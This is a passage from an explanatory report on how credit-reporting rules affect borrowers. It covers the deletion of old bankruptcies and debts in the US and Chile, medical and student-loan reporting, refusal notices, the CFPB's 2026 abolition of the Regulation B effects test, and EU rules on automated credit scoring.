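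Feedback may also pass from parents to children. Differences in parents' credit scores account statistically for 37% of the gap in early delinquency between Black and white people, about twice as much as differences in their own income do. A parent who can't borrow has less to lend a child for an overdue bill, and Black and Hispanic young people were half as likely as white young people to be authorised users on someone else's card. But parents also pass on savings, habits and neighbourhoods, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of parents' access to credit.

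## Rules on what is recorded and how lenders may use it

Some rules change what a credit file contains, either by making bureaus delete old entries or by changing what lenders report. Others restrict how lenders may use a score. The evidence is strongest for deletion, because entries are removed on a date unrelated to the borrower's finances that month.

### Deleting old records

American law makes credit bureaus remove most bad entries after seven years. A Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which people give up some of their assets and are freed from most of their debts, stays for ten. A Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which people follow a repayment plan for three to five years, could legally stay as long, but the bureaus choose to remove it after seven. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016) list limits elsewhere that range from three years for most bad entries in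 Sweden to 15 years in Brazil, with Britain at six.

One argument for limiting how far back credit records go is that a limit can give borrowers more reason to repay. When a record is very long, lenders are already nearly sure what kind of borrower they have, so one more payment, made or missed, hardly changes their opinion. Gibbs and colleagues cite a 1995 model by Vercammen that analyses when a limited history encourages repayment more than an unlimited one.

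Deleting bad records is also a way to test whether they cause harm. If a record causes defaults by making credit scarce and expensive, people should repay better once it is gone. If it only reflects a risk that exists anyway, lenders can no longer see that risk and spread its cost over all borrowers whose records now look the same.

Suppose 900 people who never went bankrupt default at a rate of 10%, and 100 former bankrupts default at 20%. Each default costs the lender $4,000. If the lender can tell the groups apart, it breaks even by charging $444 to the first group and $1,000 to the second. After deletion it has to charge everyone the same price, which depends on how the former bankrupts respond:

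| Former bankrupts' default rate after deletion | Price for everyone | Extra cost to each of the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $444 | none |
| 15% | $469 | $25 |
| 20% | $494 | $50 |
| 25% | $520 | $75 |

Deleting a record leaves the other borrowers no worse off only if the record caused the whole difference in risk. The outcome in the last row is also possible, because people who can suddenly get more credit may borrow too much.

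### What happened when bankruptcies left the file

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used two sets of credit files from Experian. One covered 1994 to 1997 and followed 44,000 people with a past Chapter 7 bankruptcy. The other covered 1997 to 2000 and followed 100,000 randomly chosen people. Musto compared people just before and just after their bankruptcy entry was deleted at ten years, and subtracted the change over the same period among past bankrupts whose entry stayed in the file.

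Deleting the bankruptcy record helped people more when the rest of their record was better. Former bankrupts who already scored around the middle of the population moved ahead of another 19% of it, and their card limits rose by $1,800. But over the next couple of years, they had lower scores, more debt and more missed payments than their original scores had predicted. Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse". The pattern resembles the last row of the table.

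Dobbie and colleagues made a better comparison for the longer run, between Chapter 13 filers, whose bankruptcy entry is deleted after seven years, and Chapter 7 filers, whose entry stays for ten. The two groups had followed almost identical paths until the seven-year point. In Equifax files covering about 300,000 people, deletion raised the average score of 594 by nine points, which corresponds to a fall in predicted default risk from 32% to 29%.

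Lenders responded strongly to this modest change. Many probably look for the bankruptcy itself as well as the score. Three years later, card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, from a starting average of $2,784, and card balances were $781 higher. The share of people with a mortgage rose by two percentage points within a year, but only among people whose bankruptcy entry was removed between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, subprime lenders were willing to give mortgages to people with bankruptcies on file.

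Dobbie and colleagues found none of the later damage that Musto reported, and neither did another study they cite. So there is little evidence that, within three years, deletion leads people into another round of debt they can't repay.

The best evidence that the record was informative comes from people whose bankruptcy had recently left the file. The researchers could still see the bankruptcy, although new lenders couldn't. Compared with people who had similar earlier scores and no bankruptcy, they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card over the next three years, against a normal rate of 19.3%. For mortgages the difference was 11.1 points, against a normal rate of 11.7%. If the visible record had been the main cause of their extra risk, most of the gap should have closed once the bankruptcy was removed. The record could still have caused part of the gap, because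 seven or ten years of expensive credit may have left some people with less savings.

### Who pays for deletion

In 2017, American credit bureaus deleted court judgments for debt and other public records, except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that, a year later, people who had a record deleted were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%.

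The study also covered people who had never had such a record. Among them, credit shifted from parts of the market where many people had one to parts where few did. When a lender can no longer see which borrowers have court judgments against them, it becomes more cautious about everyone who resembles those borrowers. Deletion therefore harmed the people with clean files who were most like those it helped.

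Chile tried deletion on a much larger scale in 2012, when a law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used bank records to predict each borrower's default risk with and without the deleted information, then compared borrowers whose predicted risk rose after the deletion with those whose predicted risk fell. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among those who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer borrowers who had short credit histories and had never defaulted lost the most, because their clean record had been one of the few things that distinguished them from people who had defaulted.

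Both studies are mainly about who gets credit, so they can't rule out some improvement in repayment. But if lenders had expected deletion to make former defaulters as likely to repay as everyone else, they would have had no reason to lend less to people with clean records.

A deletion rule can still do more good than harm. Someone who went bankrupt after an illness gains a great deal, while each of the other borrowers may lose little. Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* describes a study of car loans in which interest rates fell when bankruptcies were deleted from credit files. Deletion is a form of insurance that all borrowers pay for, and the American and Chilean evidence suggests that people with thin files pay more than their share.

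### Bad records and jobs

A bad record could also cause defaults indirectly, if someone loses or is refused a job because of it. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* that employers outside finance that use credit records for background checks employ about 37% of the Swedish workforce. They studied people who had defaulted on a pawnshop loan, using a policy change that shortened how long defaults stayed on file. According to Dobbie and colleagues' summary of the results, deleting the defaults raised employment by about three percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the next year.

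In the United States, deleting bankruptcies from credit records had an effect on employment that was close to zero. Dobbie and colleagues matched bankruptcies to the tax records of 3.5 million people. Three years after deletion, employment was 0.2 percentage points higher, and they could rule out a rise of more than 0.4 points. They also found no effect from laws in 11 states that restricted employers' credit checks.

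They attribute the difference to how rare bad records are in each country. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8% of indebted American households were late on a payment, compared with fewer than 1% of Swedish households behind on a mortgage. A bad entry may therefore look much worse to a Swedish employer than to an American one. The age of the entry may matter too, since the Swedish defaults were three years old and the American bankruptcies seven.

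American employers could also learn almost nothing about workers from recently deleted bankruptcies. People who had one were about as likely as others to be in the same job three years later. This weakens the case for letting employers see such records, although the results for the 11 states suggest that a ban wouldn't create many jobs.

### Missed payments that didn't count

During the pandemic, lenders reported many postponed payments as current. The government stopped requiring payments on federal student loans in March 2020 and restarted them in October 2023, but kept missed payments out of credit files for another year. When delinquencies reappeared in the files in early 2025, the share of student debt recorded as at least 90 days late rose from under 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

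The New York Fed estimated that a new student loan delinquency would lower the score of a borrower above 760 by an average of 171 points, and that of a borrower below 620 by about 87. Borrowers with clean records have more points to lose, as on the invented scorecard.

Both changes made scores harder to interpret. In 2024, a borrower who hadn't made a student loan payment for six months could have the same score as one who had paid every month. In 2025, the first borrower's score dropped sharply, though their ability to pay may not have changed since the month before. Scores became more informative once reporting resumed, but anyone comparing average scores in the two years would mistake the change in reporting for a sudden, steep drop in borrowers' reliability.

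The drop could also start the kind of cycle Duarte and Fonseca describe if card lenders respond by cutting limits. The cycle would be hard to measure because the government resumed collecting defaulted student loans in May 2025, which takes money from the same borrowers.

### Medical debts

The credit bureaus removed paid medical collections from credit reports in 2022 and those of $500 or less in 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that people's scores rose by an average of 25 points in the quarter after their last medical collection disappeared, but some of them were probably recovering financially anyway. Duarte, Fonseca and two colleagues compared people whose debts were just above and just below $500 and found no clear benefit from deletion.

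Many people with a small medical debt have other bad entries that keep their scores low, and VantageScore stopped counting medical collections in 2023, even those still in credit files. In January 2025 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have removed the remaining medical debts from credit files. Supporters argued that an unexpected hospital bill is poor evidence of how someone handles a loan, while lenders objected to losing information about what applicants owe. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that July.

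### Adding new kinds of data

Instalment purchases, which split a shop bill into a few payments, were long missing from most American credit files. Gibbs and colleagues describe how a bank sets its terms based on the debts it can see, and a "hidden lender" can then add a debt that makes default on the bank's loan more likely. Reporting the purchases solves that problem, but someone who splits twelve purchases in a year has then opened twelve accounts, which a scorecard built for credit cards and car loans may treat as a sign of financial distress. Affirm, one of the largest providers, began reporting all of its loans to Experian in April 2025. Two months later, Fair Isaac announced new scores designed to handle such loans, though lenders that keep using older scores won't benefit from them.

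Rent payments can help people who have no loans to report. Fannie Mae began considering them in its underwriting system in 2021, after finding that 17% of a sample of rejected applicants who hadn't recently owned a home would have qualified if their rent had counted. Since April 2025, California has required larger landlords to offer tenants the option of having on-time rent reported. Reporting only on-time payments protects tenants from a bad entry, but a file without rent payments could then belong to a tenant who pays late or to one who never signed up.

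In a model by Padilla and Pagano, cited by Gibbs and colleagues, credit bureaus discourage default most when they record only defaults. If lenders can also see years of punctual payments, one default does less damage to a borrower's reputation, so the borrower has less reason to avoid it. But such a system would serve people with empty files badly, because nothing they did could improve their records.

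Bank-account data show income and spending, which credit files leave out, so they might help lenders distinguish between people with thin files. But applicants usually choose whether to share them. In the earlier group of 100 thin-file applicants, half had a 10% risk of default and half had a 40% risk, and all got loans from a lender that accepts risks of up to 30%. If 40 of the safer people share their bank data, the remaining 60 have an average risk of 35%, and the lender refuses them. Those 60 include ten of the safer people, who only wanted to keep their spending private and would have got loans if nobody had shared data.

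Lenders can also keep information out of credit records without any rule requiring it. Some now advertise that they check applicants' files without a hard inquiry. This spares applicants a small drop in score, but as Gibbs and colleagues point out, the next lender can't see that they have been looking for credit.

### Notices of refusal

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them.

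Complex models make it harder for lenders to meet their legal duty to give reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they couldn't simply tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons didn't accurately describe why the model had refused someone. In *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), the law firm Covington objected that the agency had gone beyond existing law without consulting the public, and had created uncertainty for lenders that use new technology. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on the same subject, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the duty to give reasons didn't depend on that circular and remains.

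A notice explains one decision, but it can affect the next score if the applicant acts on it. When a lender with a cutoff of 638 refuses the borrower who has 608 points on the invented scorecard, the notice would give the late car payment as the main reason (54 points below the best category), followed by high card utilisation (36 points below). The borrower can't undo the late payment but would qualify by paying $1,000 off the card, which a list of reasons in order of importance doesn't show. The notice also doesn't have to include a warning that the loan itself might be a bad idea.

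### The end of the federal effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. A lending practice that disadvantaged a protected group could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Suppose a lender's scorecard approves 20% of applicants from a protected racial group, and an alternative would approve 35% of them and earn the same profit. Under the old test, the lender could lose a case for keeping the first scorecard even if it had never considered race.

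In November 2025, the CFPB proposed abolishing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and on April 22, 2026, it adopted the rule as proposed, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The change took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act doesn't provide for an effects test. A lender still breaks the law if it treats people differently because of race, or deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race.

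The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The CFPB reads this phrase as a reference to intent. By contrast, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws on housing and age discrimination because those laws refer to the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect".

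*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counters that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Court had already accepted such claims. Congress later amended the Act several times without removing the test. Husch Blackwell notes that no appeals court has clearly settled the question.

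The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026 to challenge the CFPB's rule, but didn't ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, and the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

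Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. Lenders are fighting the state laws too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that such a rule pushes lenders towards race-based decisions, which federal law forbids. A lender that must keep the gap in approval rates between racial groups small has a reason to look at applicants' race when it designs its model.

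The effects test covered who got a loan but not what happened to borrowers afterwards. It was still less likely to hurt them than demographic parity would be. A lender only had to adopt an alternative that served its business about as well, so it didn't have to make many loans it expected to lose money on. In the one-step model, loans that are profitable for a cautious lender raise borrowers' scores on average. Abolishing the test removes one legal reason for lenders to look for such loans, though they still have a financial reason.

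### Who applies, and separate cutoffs

The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, which affects the feedback loop before a lender makes any decision. Regulation B's ban used to cover lenders' "acts or practices", such as avoiding Black neighbourhoods when choosing where to open branches or advertise. It now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of race or another protected characteristic.

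The National Consumer Law Center expects lenders to use online advertising to offer good loans to some groups and subprime loans to others. Husch Blackwell sees a possible benefit in that lenders can now aim advertisements at women, for example, with less fear that men will claim they were discouraged from applying. People who never see an advertisement may never apply, and a comparison of approval rates would leave them out.

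The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people whom a lender's normal standards would exclude. These programmes were the clearest legal way to set separate cutoffs for disadvantaged groups, and the outcome-based lending that Liu and colleagues propose generally needs such cutoffs. For-profit lenders can no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. If they use another protected characteristic, such as age, they must have evidence that each participant would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. Non-profit and government programmes are mostly unaffected.

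A lender could still set a lower cutoff for poorer neighbourhoods. But the new commentary on Regulation B forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs as a stand-in for race, even when the aim is to help a group, so the lender's reasons for choosing those neighbourhoods would matter. Critics say the restrictions will end programmes that counteract past exclusion. The argument for the restrictions is that two applicants with the same risk should get the same answer. Neither argument depends on whether the extra borrowers repay, which determines how the loans affect their later scores.

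### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published on July 24, 2026, postponed them. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), by the leasing trade association Leaseurope, lists December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include most credit models.

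Supporters of the delay wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The delay also means another 16 months of lending without these safeguards. The amending law gives developers a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make it easier to check scores for racial bias.

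Unlike the American rules, the AI Act mentions feedback loops. Developers must look for biases in their data, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next. A lender that keeps refusing people with thin credit files has this kind of feedback problem, which exploratory loans could address.

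However, the Act addresses the model's errors, and a loan can harm a borrower even when the model is right. If a lender correctly predicts that 30% of a group will default, and charges enough to cover the losses, its data may be unbiased while the group's scores fall. It is also unclear how many traditional scorecards the Act covers, because lawyers disagree about whether a simple logistic regression counts as AI.

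### Two rulings on automated scores

European data protection law generally lets people refuse to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people usually have a right to human review. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case arose after a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had produced her score and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

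Without that ruling, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. The bureau would have said that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender wouldn't have known how the bureau had calculated the score. But a bureau's duties now depend on how lenders use its scores, and the bureau may not know this. A lender might also try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each decision while always following the score.

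On the same day, the Court also ruled that a private bureau can't keep a record of the discharge of a person's debts longer than the public insolvency register does. Germany's register deletes this record after six months, and SCHUFA had kept it for three years. Six months is much shorter than the seven or ten years in the American studies, so the limit probably removes more information that lenders would find useful, and it helps people much sooner after their debts are cleared.

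The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her personal data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer can see.

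The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. For the borrower with 608 points, the explanation might be that a card balance below $2,500 would have produced a score of 644. This is more useful than a list of reasons, but it is also more helpful to someone who plans to borrow the $1,000 from a relative to pay down the card just before applying. Like the American notices, the two rulings on automated decisions give people rights over the current decision but leave them responsible for improving the next one.

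### Proposals aimed at the cycle itself

Herrine, in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, argues that equal access to credit is the wrong goal when people start from very unequal positions. Even when scores are accurate and lenders don't discriminate, expensive loans can lead to defaults and then to more expensive loans. Herrine prefers redistribution and social insurance, which help people through a bad month without adding to their debts. This preference fits evidence that many young adults' first bad entries come from unpaid phone and utility bills.

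Herrine also suggests a carefully designed cap on interest rates. In the earlier example with 100 identical-looking borrowers, 11 defaulted only if they had to pay more than $900 in interest. A cap of $900 would prevent those defaults. But a lender that wrongly expected a 25% default rate would need to charge $1,333, so it would stop lending to the group and never discover its mistake. If each default costs the lender $4,000, the cap would also make it unprofitable to lend to any group with a default rate above about 18%, even if the loans would have raised the members' scores.

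A milder proposal would require or encourage bureaus to consider how risky a loan was when they judge the borrower. Missing payments on a loan at 700% interest would then count less against the borrower than missing them on a cheap loan. This would directly weaken the link between expensive credit and a bad score, but American lenders would first have to start reporting interest rates to the bureaus.
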